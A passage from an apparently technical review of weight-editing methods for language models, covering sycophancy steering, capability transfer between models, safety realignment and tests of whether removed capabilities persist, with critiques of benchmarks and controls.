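A small random change to the weights might also change the scores, so Hou and colleagues ran a control on the 2B model. They made five versions, each time multiplying each of the same weights by a random factor between 0.92 and 1.08. The five versions averaged 24.02 on reasoning, below the untouched model's 24.96. Moving the 2B model towards the 8B model at α = 0.02 gave 26.66, higher than any of the five.

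However, much of that gain comes from one benchmark, VisuLogic, whose questions have four options. The 2B model scored only 16.7% on it, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and even the 8B model scored just 27.0%. The edited model's 26.2% at α = 0.04 may therefore mean only that it gave more answers in the expected form. Leaving VisuLogic out changes the comparison:

| Edit to the 2B model | Change on all five benchmarks | Change without VisuLogic |
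|---|---|---|
| Towards 8B, α = 0.02 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Towards 8B, α = 0.04 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Random factors, average | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The control's random factors typically change a weight by 4.6%, which doesn't exactly match either edit. If the two models' weights are unrelated but similar in size, α = 0.02 changes a weight by about 3% and α = 0.04 by nearly 6%. The control is therefore closer in size to the stronger edit, which did no better than chance when VisuLogic was left out. The 32B-to-4B result is more convincing because its gain at α = 0.02 rises to 2.5 points without VisuLogic, but Hou and colleagues ran no random control for that pair.

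### Setting a limit on a control task

Task arithmetic had a simple rule for choosing the scaling factor. To make image models forget a task, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted its task vector at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday images that served as the control task. These are the results for ViT-L/14, averaged over eight tasks:

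| Edit | Accuracy on tasks to forget | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning to increase the error | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did but caused little forgetting. This comparison works like the equal-damage control described earlier and shows that the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

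For text, Ilharco and colleagues limited the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia articles to 0.5. Subtracting a task vector from the language model GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector changed neither figure.

Subtraction worked less well for tasks on which fine-tuning had improved the model only a little. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that a small improvement makes the task vector's direction less clear. If so, the method is least suited to removing a behaviour the model already shows strongly. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but setting a limit on control accuracy is still a common way to choose an edit's strength.

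### Contrastive weight steering

A task vector can include changes unrelated to the target, such as a habit of giving short answers. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, address this by fine-tuning two copies of a model in opposite directions. One of their targets is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The procedure has four steps:

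1. Ask the model simple questions twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction to be the opposite.
2. Remove the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling factor and add it to a model to increase sycophancy, or subtract it to reduce sycophancy.

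Changes that both copies share cancel out. If a weight rises by 0.5 in both, the difference is 0. If it rises by 0.3 in the sycophantic copy and falls by 0.2 in the other, the difference is 0.5. The two sets of answers serve the same purpose as CNT's contrast pairs, but this method edits every weight that fine-tuning changed, while CNT edits only a small selection.

Fierro and Roger compared weight editing with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations whenever the model runs. Xu and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to changing the layer's bias. It shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, whereas the effect of changing a weight matrix depends on the input, which may help weight edits work on unfamiliar questions.

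On sycophancy tests that differed substantially from the training data, weight steering changed the models' behaviour more than activation steering did before general abilities began to decline. The advantage was clearer in the content of the answers than in their tone. Fierro and Roger also trained models on mathematics questions where the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested them on questions where it was always wrong. Weight steering was again better at reducing the resulting sycophancy. But they tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions and mainly compared weight steering with one kind of activation steering.

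A different group, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), compared edits in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They instructed two models to be sycophantic, applied edits meant to prevent it, and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100. They also measured the models' scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Model | Edit | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
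|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation steering | 53.7 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive weight steering | 24.9 | 68.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 64.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Activation steering | 10.9 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Contrastive weight steering | 5.8 | 71.4 | 80.4 |

Whether weight steering or activation steering does less damage to other abilities can depend on the direction of the edit. Weight steering reduced sycophancy more than activation steering in both models, with almost the same effect on MMLU and better GSM8K scores. When the aim was to increase sycophancy, the two methods reached nearly the same level in Qwen, 91.0 for weight steering and 90.5 for activation steering. But weight steering did far more harm to mathematics, with GSM8K falling to 63.8, compared with 75.7 after activation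 steering.

Perin and colleagues also tested their own method, which converts an activation-steering vector into a permanent weight change without training. It reduced sycophancy more than the other two methods did, to 14.6 in Llama and 3.1 in Qwen, with little effect on MMLU or GSM8K scores.

### Comparing methods at every strength

These tables give only one strength per method, and that choice can change which method looks better. Perin and colleagues chose the setting that increased the trait most while keeping answers reasonably coherent, then reversed its sign for the suppression tests. A method that did badly in those tests might have suppressed the trait with much less damage at half the strength.

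Fine-tuning to increase the error lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3% in the table above, which shows this edit only at full strength. When Ilharco and colleagues blended the fine-tuned model with the original in varying proportions, the blends achieved better combinations of forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than subtracting the task vector did.

A fair comparison runs each method over a wide range of strengths and plots the change in the target capability against collateral loss. The result is a trade-off curve for each method. In this invented example, two methods remove rhyming from a model:

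| Scaling factor | Method 1, drop in rhyming | Method 1, MMLU loss | Method 2, drop in rhyming | Method 2, MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 points | 0.2 | 13 points | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 47 points | 0.8 | 25 points | 0.3 |
| 1 | 80 points | 3.2 | 45 points | 1.2 |

Method 1 at half strength removes more rhyming than Method 2 at full strength and does less damage. Comparing both methods at full strength hides this advantage, because Method 1 then removes more rhyming but also does more damage. Comparisons at equal scaling factors are misleading because a factor of 1 can mean a large change in one method and a small one in another. A trade-off curve avoids this problem by plotting the amount of rhyming removed against the damage, without using the scaling factor as an axis.

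If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how much damage is acceptable. For a weight transfer, the curve should come from varying both the number of copied weights and the scaling factor, then keeping the combinations that give the largest target change at each level of damage. A curve for random weights is also useful for comparison. In Ilharco and colleagues' plots, the task vector initially reduced accuracy on the target tasks much faster than on ImageNet, while the random vector reduced both at more similar rates.

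Someone who wants a single edit can set a limit on damage and choose the edit with the strongest effect within that limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for activation steering with four models and seven behaviours, using limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. An edit qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for each of three benchmarks stayed within the limit. Raj then tested the chosen edits on new questions without adjusting them.

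| Limit on damage | Edits chosen | Target effect held up | Damage stayed within limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |

At the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 edits passed both tests. With the strictest limit, the intended effect nearly always appeared again on new questions, but edits that had seemed to do no damage often failed the damage test. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may reflect the cautious confidence intervals rather than real damage. Even so, a strength that barely meets a tight limit in the search is likely to fail a second test.

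### Damage that an average can hide

A trade-off curve shows only the damage its benchmark measures. MMLU averages 57 subjects, so a severe loss in one of them barely changes the overall score. If an edit cut the score in a subject of average size from 65% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, the overall score would fall by 40/57, or about 0.7 points, which is within a one-point tolerance.

MMLU's format can hide damage as well. In one of Perin and colleagues' tests, contrastive weight steering completely stopped Qwen from giving malicious answers. MMLU fell only from 71.8 to 70.9, but GSM8K fell from 78.5 to 15.7. Choosing a letter is much easier than writing out several steps of arithmetic, so an edit can ruin the second while leaving the first almost intact. The scores alone don't show whether the model lost the ability to do arithmetic or stopped presenting its answers in the expected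 form.

Adding more multiple-choice benchmarks may not help. Raj protected MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, on science and common sense, yet GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average at the 3-point limit. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear for only 14 of the 56 edits, so the average is better evidence of a problem than the result for any single edit.

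An edit is especially likely to damage skills close to its target. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tested three unlearning methods on two models, using 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages as the material to forget. The average damage always fell with distance from the forgotten subject. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, the most destructive of the three methods, which trains a model to make larger errors on the chosen text.

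| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning | Change in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages to forget | 5.0 times as high | −9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.5 times as high | −3.6 points |
| Passages on other topics | 2.3 times as high | −2.9 points |

*What Should LLMs Forget* similarly reports that, among the examples a model was supposed to retain, performance fell most on those whose internal representations were closest to those of the forgotten examples. Both results come from unlearning by training, so the pattern may be weaker or stronger for edits that copy weights.

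The quadratic model suggests why the pattern might carry over. An unrelated ability has an A′ near zero, so a weak edit hardly affects it. A closely related ability is likely to respond to the same weight changes as the target, so its A′ is likely to be negative when the edit removes the target, and damage initially grows in proportion to α. Lowering α then reduces the benefit and the damage at about the same rate, and only a more selective mask or a different direction can reduce the damage without also reducing the benefit.

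The tests for collateral damage should therefore include the abilities most closely related to the target. For an edit that removes rhyming, these could be writing in metre, counting syllables and recognising words that sound alike. For one that removes a programming language, they would include similar languages. Each related ability needs its own trade-off curve or limit, as in Raj's method, where every protected benchmark had to pass. Otherwise, averaging across dozens of subjects unrelated to verse could hide a large loss in syllable counting.

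## Experiments that add a capability

Researchers have copied weights between models to recover scientific ability in nine languages, make chatbots refuse harmful requests, and improve mathematical ability. In most of these experiments, the donor and recipient were derived from the same base model, so the recipient may already have had some of the ability it appeared to gain.

### New and latent abilities

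A latent ability is one that a model has but rarely shows. In the earlier unit-conversion example, copying s = 1 switched on factors that the recipient already had, without adding any. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction for training. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviour the model can already produce, while creation widens the range of behaviour it can produce.

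A low score before the edit doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or has it in latent form. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that both kinds of model can start from the same score, and that a latent ability may need very little training to appear. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this with a model that learned to match medical terms with their catalogue numbers. The pairs it learned fastest were those it already partly knew but could not reliably produce when it always chose the most likely next word. It had finished learning these by the tenth pass through the data, but was still learning the others in the twentieth.

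Before editing the recipient, an experimenter can test whether it already has the capability by describing the task clearly in the prompt with a few worked examples, or by sampling many answers. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100, although some correct answers may be lucky guesses. If neither method works, the experimenter can fine-tune the recipient briefly and compare how quickly it learns the task with how quickly a model that cannot already have the capability does. Failure on all these tests is weaker evidence than success, since a better prompt might have worked.

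### Recovering science in nine languages

Jin and colleagues used the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B as the recipient and the general-instruction version as the donor. They aimed to add science ability in nine languages, including Arabic, Korean and Swahili, while preserving the recipient's mathematics ability in English and Chinese.

Their method, ACT (Activation-Guided Channel-wise Ability Transfer), runs both models on the same 1,500 examples for each language and subject, and compares the output of every channel, or matrix row:

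channel score = average of |donor's output − recipient's output|

The average covers all the tokens in the answers. ACT ranks the channels of all layers together, selects the top few percent for each ability, and moves their weights part of the way towards the donor's. A short round of fine-tuning can follow.

Few of the channels whose outputs differ most are also among those whose weights differ most. The overlap between the top 1% of channels on each measure was 3.8% to 5.6% for mathematics and science in English and Arabic, and 2.7% to 21.7% across all 11 languages, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Jin and colleagues conclude that comparing outputs can find weights that matter for an ability even if fine-tuning changed them little.

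A channel can also rank high because earlier layers give it different inputs in the two models. Suppose its weight is 2 in both, but its input is 1 in the recipient and 3 in the donor. Its outputs are then 2 and 6, even though copying its weight changes nothing.

The selection also depends more on language than on subject. The lists for Arabic mathematics and Arabic science shared 80.9% of their channels, while those for Arabic and English science shared 26.5%. A transfer meant for Arabic science may therefore mainly add general ability in Arabic.

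The table separates the effect of copying from that of fine-tuning. All figures are average accuracies.

| Model or edit | Mathematics, English and Chinese | Science, nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 88.2% | 12.3% |
| Donor | 78.0% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic only | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| ACT copying only | 87.4% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 81.2% | 16.7% |
| Task arithmetic, then fine-tuning | 84.0% | 17.1% |
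| DARE, then fine-tuning | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| ACT copying, then fine-tuning | 85.0% | 19.2% |

Copying alone raised the science score by 3.7 points, fine-tuning alone by 4.4, and the two together by 6.9. Fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score by 7.0 points on its own, but by only 3.2 when copying came first.

It is hard to tell exactly how much copying and fine-tuning each contributed, because Jin and colleagues used a larger copy before fine-tuning than when they tested copying alone, and they report no result for the larger copy on its own. For copying alone, they took the top 1% of channels for each language, together 4.73% of the model's weights, and moved them 40% of the way toward the donor's values. Before fine-tuning, they took the top 9%, or 11.35% of the weights, and moved them 70% of the way. Compared with fine-tuning alone, copying first raised the science score in six languages,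 including by 10.0 points in Telugu, but lowered it in Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese.

It is doubtful that the model got better at science. The questions come from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the donor did no better. The recipient's 12.3% is roughly what a model would score if it guessed on half the questions and gave no recognisable answer to the rest. ACT may mainly have made the model answer in the expected form. Counting the valid answers and measuring accuracy among them would show whether it did. Giving the untouched recipient a few worked examples in each language would show whether it could do as well.

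A second experiment combined three specialised versions of Llama-2-13B, for mathematics, science and code. ACT averaged 41.8% across the three subjects, and task arithmetic averaged 41.6%. Each of ACT's masks covered 90% of the channels, so this comparison hardly tests how well ACT selects channels.

### Declining harmful requests

CNT's additions needed far fewer weights. Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the donor for Hermes-2-Pro and Salesforce's SFR-Iterative-DPO, two models that other developers had built on Llama 3 8B. Both follow instructions but often comply with requests they should refuse. The researchers tested them on the 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests described earlier. They chose the weights by path score and used CNT's halving search to set the number, copying 0.023% of the weights into Hermes and 0.012% into the Salesforce model.

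Zhao and colleagues compared CNT with LoRA fine-tuning and Model Surgery. The LoRA fine-tuning used 4,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Model Surgery edits a model's weights, without a donor, to make toxic output less likely. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Method | Hermes, handled correctly | Hermes, MMLU | Salesforce, handled correctly | Salesforce, MMLU |
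|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNT | +44.67 | +0.23 | +37.00 | +0.28 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | +34.34 | −0.22 | +33.50 | −0.16 |
| Model Surgery | +26.67 | −4.50 | +30.83 | −12.48 |

CNT beat LoRA by 10.3 points on one recipient and 3.5 on the other. The MMLU scores don't clearly separate these two methods, since the 0.23-point difference is only about 32 questions. Model Surgery did so much damage that more than 40% of its answers to harmful requests were garbled or irrelevant instead of proper refusals. CNT saved no time over LoRA, which took about an hour. CNT's advantage is that nobody has to write refusals for it, although Meta had already trained the donor to refuse.

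With 128 contrast pairs, the edited Hermes handled 94.66% of these requests correctly. That was a gain of 44.67 points, so it must have started at about 50%, the score of a model that answers every request. The edited model still made 32 errors in 600 requests. Zhao and colleagues don't break these down, but if all of them were refusals of harmless requests, the model would be refusing about one harmless request in nine.

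The donor was closely related to both recipients, so the experiment gives little evidence about more distant donors. MMLU was the only test of other abilities, so the experiment could have missed a decline in writing code, following a format or holding a long conversation. The additions also had no random-weight control, whether matched by the number of weights or by the size of the change.

The recipients probably had most of this ability already. To decline a harmful request, a model has to recognise it and write a refusal, and models built on Llama 3 can probably do both. Zhao and colleagues don't report the obvious test, which is to put an instruction to refuse harmful requests at the start of the unmodified recipient's prompt. If the recipient then handled about 95% of the 600 requests correctly, CNT would have changed the model's default behaviour rather than added an ability.

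### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

*NLSR* (Neuron-Level Safety Realignment; Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an older method, restored the same kind of behaviour after fine-tuning on customers' data had weakened it. It copied weights from a safer reference model into the fine-tuned model.

They built this donor by extrapolation. They used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B on harmless answers, which gave the weights w₀, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, which gave wₐ. The donor goes 90% further in the same direction:

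donor = wₐ + 0.9 × (wₐ − w₀)

A weight that rose from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second round of training is 0.39 in the donor. NLSR then selects the 20% of LoRA weights that contribute most to safe answers. It copies these weights from the donor in roughly half of the layers, favouring layers where the recipient's weights differ most from the donor's.

The test models had learned to classify film reviews from 1,000 examples, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. On average, NLSR cut unsafe answers to harmful questions from 61.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 95%. SafeLoRA, a method that corrects whole layers, only brought unsafe answers down to 53.1%.

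Part of the effect doesn't depend on which weights NLSR selects. With 5% harmful examples, copying randomly chosen weights cut unsafe answers from 56.6% to 46.1%, and copying the selected ones cut them to 20.4%.

Extrapolation also reduced unsafe answers. On two other tasks, news classification and GSM8K, copying from the ordinary safety-trained model left unsafe answers at 44.4% and 41.5%, while copying from the extrapolated donor lowered them to 29.9% and 25.1%. These figures are rough, because the main comparison gives 19.7% and 15.4% for what appear to be the same settings.

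Yi and colleagues had themselves trained the recipient to behave safely before fine-tuning damaged that behaviour. Some of it survived, since the damaged models gave unsafe answers 61.1% of the time, compared with 76.3% for models without any safety training. NLSR therefore strengthened a behaviour that was still partly there. The tests don't show whether fine-tuning had erased the rest or only overridden it.

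### Whole matrices and the gap-recovery measure

*Beyond Learning* (February 2026) describes transplants of whole matrices between two generations of Microsoft's Phi models, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. The selection method resembles ACT's. The researchers compared the average size of each matrix's output in the two models, then copied the donor's weights in full for the 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 matrices where it differed most.

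The test was 50 mathematics problems, with a limit on answer length that ranged from 32 to 512 tokens. At each limit, the model with the higher score served as the donor. The study measures success by how much of the gap between the two models the edit closes:

gap recovery = 100 × (edited − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

By this measure, ACT's copying recovered 28% of the gap in science, or 52% with fine-tuning. These are some of the results for the transplants, each with the best of the five numbers of matrices:

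| Models and answer limit | Matrices copied | Recipient | Donor | Edited | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 32 tokens | 16 | 6% | 8% | 12% | 300% |
| Phi, 128 tokens | 64 | 16% | 30% | 26% | 71% |
| Phi, 256 tokens | 8 | 34% | 34% | 36% | Undefined |
| Phi, 512 tokens | 8 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Gemma, 128 tokens | 64 | 6% | 22% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma, 512 tokens | 64 | 6% | 30% | 14% | 33% |

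A gap recovery of 100% means the edited model matches the donor. Recovery can exceed 100% if the two models have different strengths. Suppose the recipient solves 30 out of 100 problems and the donor solves 40, with 20 solved by both. A model that solved every problem that either of them solves would solve 50, for a gap recovery of (50 − 30)/(40 − 30), or 200%. *Beyond Learning* attributes the 300% to copied and original matrices working together in this way.

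Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The recipient solved three problems, the donor four and the edited model six. Because the donor and recipient differ by only one problem, each extra correct answer adds 100 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered. If the edit did nothing and true accuracy stayed at 6%, a single trial would still have an 8% chance of six or more correct answers. With five independent trials, the chance that at least one would reach six is about one in three.

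An edit that only shortened the answers would also raise the score, because the prompt calls for step-by-step working and a boxed final answer, and few solutions fit into 32 tokens. Gemma's gain could also come from following the instructions, which the base model wasn't trained to do. Adding a few boxed solutions to the prompt would show how much the unedited base model could already do. The study also doesn't test other abilities, although 64 matrices are about a third of Gemma's.

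Counting individual problems is more informative than measuring the gap between two averages. Lee and colleagues copied runs of layers from reasoning-trained models and found that the edited models solved 18.1% of the problems that the recipients had failed, compared with 10.0% when the layers came from elsewhere. On 413 problems that they had not used to choose the layers, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of six models. One of the five, a Ministral model with 8 billion weights, improved even though its donor scored lower than the recipient, so its gap recovery would be negative.

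Reasoning training makes models write longer solutions, so Lee and colleagues also tested five unmodified recipients by making them continue whenever they stopped before a set length. On the 87 problems used to choose the layers, this worked better than copying the layers in two of the five, which suggests that those two had a latent ability to solve more problems by writing more. On the harder AIME problems, copying the layers worked better in four of the five, sometimes with shorter solutions, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Outside mathematics, copying the layers changed accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by between −5.0 and +2.8 points.

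### Computing new weights without a donor

A capability can sometimes be added without a donor model. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 access to a small trained network and information about a new task, such as a rule or a few examples. Claude wrote a program that reads the network's weights and calculates new values for some of them, without gradient descent. The researchers allowed up to eight checks per session and kept the version with the best overall result among those that barely reduced the network's old abilities.

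One of the networks was a small transformer that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Its training data included "jump" only as a one-word command, and it got every longer command containing "jump" wrong. The program set the input weights for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and wrote new output weights for the jumping action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the longer "jump" commands from 0% to 99.8%, without affecting the old commands.

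The input change alone achieved nothing and the output change alone reached 26.9%, so these weights depend on each other much as a and b did in the two-weight example. Fine-tuning on commands generated from the same grammar reached 99.6%, but it changed 152,718 weights.

In another test, a simulated agent could walk to an object but never picked one up. After a program used eight demonstrations to change 21,482 of its weights, the agent picked up the object in 98.4% of attempts, and its success rate at walking to an object rose by 0.4 points. Training the agent to imitate the same demonstrations achieved at most 1.1% success at picking up the object when its walking performance had to be preserved.

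A model can therefore score 0% at the start and still have most of an ability. The transformer could already combine words, and the agent could already find its way to objects. The programs added what was missing and connected it to these skills.

Li and colleagues also tried two tasks for which they had found no suitable computation in the network. One program taught a transformer to replace symbols according to a new table. The transformer got every short input right, but only 5.95% when the task combined the replacement with an older operation. Fine-tuning on data generated from the same rule reached 100%. The other program added five image classes that the network's features didn't clearly separate. It reached 17.2% on them, while a simple existing method reached 21.7%. These results each come from a single session, but they suggest that creating a missing computation is harder than connecting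 existing ones.

The programs also work on networks where copying the weights does not. Li and colleagues took ten edits written for three image networks and copied each into five networks trained from other random starting values. The average gains ranged from −1.42 to +0.01 points. Rerunning the programs to calculate new values for each network kept 83% to 110% of the original gains. Between networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights, copying achieved 96% and 87% of the gains from rerunning. Rerunning the programs might help when no closely related model has the target capability, but Li and colleagues have not yet tried it on large language models.

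### Recipients that start without the ability

The surest way to rule out a latent ability is to choose a recipient that has had no chance to acquire it, and an early checkpoint comes reasonably close. In the attention-head transplant described earlier, from *Copying Before Suppression*, every early checkpoint went from favouring a wrong answer to favouring the right one. The copied head worked with the early model's own signals, so the change came from the head's learned weights rather than from an answer copied from the donor.

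Lee and colleagues varied the donor's training by copying layers from successive stages of reasoning training into the base model, OLMo 3 7B. On their 87 problems, the earliest donor added 0.4 points, the donor at 12,000 steps added 11.5, and the donor at 20,000 steps added 14.6. This suggests that the gain depends on what the donor has learned. However, the two latest donors added only 6.9 and 8.0 points, and on AIME even the earliest donor helped, while later donors showed no steady trend.

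An untrained recipient network is an even stricter test. In *Neurons Are All You Need*, Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues (2026) raised such a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 11% to 42%, compared with 98% for the donor. However, they used an unusual architecture and have not released its details.

Invented facts would make a simple test of weight transfer between language models. An experimenter could train a donor model on conversion factors for made-up units, then copy the selected weights into a related model that was not trained on those factors. No prompt could elicit the factors from the recipient before the transfer, so correct conversions afterwards would have to come from the copied weights.

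The table compares the main experiments. The last column gives the likeliest state of the recipient before the edit.

| Experiment | Donor and recipient | Selection | Amount changed | Target capability | Other abilities | Baseline | Ability before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, copying only | Qwen2.5-7B, general to mathematics | Difference in channel outputs | 4.73% of weights, moved 40% of the way | Science, 12.3% to 16.0% | Mathematics, −0.8 points | Task arithmetic, 13.4% | Unclear; the gain may be in answer format |
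| ACT with fine-tuning | Same | Same | 11.35%, moved 70% of the way, then all weights | Science, 12.3% to 19.2% | Mathematics, −3.2 points | Fine-tuning only, 16.7% | Same |
| CNT, Hermes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Hermes-2-Pro | Path score | 0.023% of weights | Requests handled correctly, +44.67 points | MMLU, +0.23 points | LoRA, +34.34 points | Probably latent |
| CNT, Salesforce | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to SFR-Iterative-DPO | Path score | 0.012% of weights | Requests handled correctly, +37.00 points | MMLU, +0.28 points | LoRA, +33.50 points | Probably latent |
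| NLSR | Extrapolated model to fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Contribution to safe answers | 20% of LoRA weights in about half the layers | Unsafe answers, 61.1% to 22.8% | Film reviews, +0.3 points | SafeLoRA, 53.1% | Weakened but present |
| Matrix transplant, 512 tokens | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned to base | Difference in matrix outputs | 64 matrices | Mathematics, 6% to 14% | Not tested | None | Probably latent in part |
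| Layer transplant | Reasoning-trained to instruction-tuned, six pairs | Change in activation pattern | 15% to 35% of layers | Mathematics, +3.2 to +5.1 points | Factual recall, −5.0 to +2.8 points | Blocks from elsewhere, a loss on average | Latent in part |
| WeightCode, "jump" | No donor | Written program | 257 weights | Commands, 0% to 99.8% | Old commands, no change | Fine-tuning on generated commands, 99.6% | Could combine words but not use this one |
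| WeightCode, picking up | No donor | Written program | 21,482 weights | Success, 0% to 98.4% | Old task, +0.4 points | Imitation training, 1.1% | Could navigate but not pick up |

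## Removing a capability and checking that it is gone

After a capability is removed, it can be unclear whether the model still has it. A chatbot that stops answering in rhyme may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability in its weights but no longer use it. A single test of the edited model cannot distinguish these cases, so in several recent experiments researchers also try to bring the capability back.

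### Overwriting, zeroing and training

Overwriting weights, as in CNT, requires a donor model that lacks the capability. Zeroing the chosen weights or training against the capability doesn't require a donor. Training against a capability uses gradient descent to change the weights until the model does badly on examples of it, usually with a second loss term that protects other abilities. Task-vector negation and contrastive weight steering, covered earlier, also start with training.

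These edits can have different results even on the same weights. Suppose a model answers in rhyme whenever the sum of two weights, a and b, is above 0.5. The donor has a = −0.8 and b = 0.9, which sum to 0.1, so it doesn't rhyme.

| Edit to the recipient | a | b | Signal | Rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Copy the donor's a | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Set a to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
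| Train against rhyming | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |

Copying a works because its new value cancels most of what b still contributes. But b hasn't changed, and moving a back to 0 would make the model rhyme again. Training lowers both weights, but it stops just below the threshold, so a small change in either weight could also restore the rhymes.

### Removing a bias with the original model's weights

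To test bias removal, Zhao and colleagues first made Llama-3-8B-Instruct biased by fine-tuning it on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes about race, gender, profession and religion. They then copied weights back from the original model. They measured the result with a stereotype score, which is 50 for an unbiased model and 100 for a completely biased one. A second score, ICAT, is higher for models with less bias and better language modelling.

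| Model | Stereotype score | ICAT | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (donor) | 65.66 | 63.53 | 68.32 |
| Biased (recipient) | 77.47 | 43.65 | 67.50 |
| Random weights copied | 77.12 | 44.31 | 67.67 |
| Weights with the largest gradients copied | 75.48 | 47.28 | 67.76 |
| CNT | 64.73 | 63.22 | 68.25 |

CNT closed 108% of the gap in stereotype score between the two models, compared with 17% for gradient selection and 3% for random selection. Gradient selection may have done badly because it chooses weights without using the donor's values. Copying the weights that had changed most would have been a stronger baseline, but it wasn't tested in this comparison.

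All three edits have a reported transfer rate of 0.023, or 2.3%, which is about 184 million weights. The other edits copied 0.012% to 0.24% of the weights. The figure may be a misprint for 0.023%, which would fit that range. If it is correct, this removal needed roughly ten times as many weights as the largest of the other edits.

This is also close to the easiest removal possible, because the donor is the recipient's own earlier version. Copying every weight would have undone the fine-tuning exactly. Copying a subset is useful only if the recipient has since learned something worth keeping, and this one had learned only the stereotypes. Even its MMLU score moved back towards the donor's. A harder test would be to teach a model a useful skill and a bias together, then try to remove only the bias.

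CNT's main deletion test concerned models' refusals, and copying suppressed most of that behaviour with little average loss in general ability.

### Why zeroing the same weights did less

In one model from that test, Zhao and colleagues also set the selected weights to zero instead of copying the donor's values. The behaviour remained, and the model lost more of its other abilities than it did with copying. After zeroing, it scored 62.86 on MMLU and 22.63 on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, compared with 68.14 and 30.55 after copying.

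Zhao and colleagues speculate that the donor's weights produce "counter-activations" that partly cancel the signals from the remaining weights. This cancellation occurs in the example above, where copying *a* works but zeroing it doesn't. They haven't reported measuring activations to test the idea. If they are right, the copied weights may hide a capability that other weights still support.

Zeroing may do more damage than copying simply because it changes the recipient's weights much more. Related models usually have similar weights. If a weight is 0.30 in the recipient and 0.29 in the donor, copying moves it by 0.01 and zeroing moves it by 0.30. Moving each weight as far as copying does, but in a random direction, would show how much the donor's particular values matter.

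### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test fine-tunes the edited model briefly on the removed capability. Fast recovery suggests that much of the capability was still in the weights. But any capable model learns something from examples, so the test needs a reference model that never had the capability. These invented figures show how often four models answer in rhyme after training on different numbers of examples:

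| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned to rhyme | 5% | 9% | 24% | 55% |
| Edited model A | 5% | 68% | 85% | 90% |
| Edited model B | 5% | 10% | 26% | 57% |
| Edited model C | 5% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

All three edits look equally good before relearning. Model A evidently kept most of the ability, while model B learns at the same rate as a reference model that never had it. Model C learns more slowly than the reference model, which suggests that the edit damaged its ability to learn or write in general.

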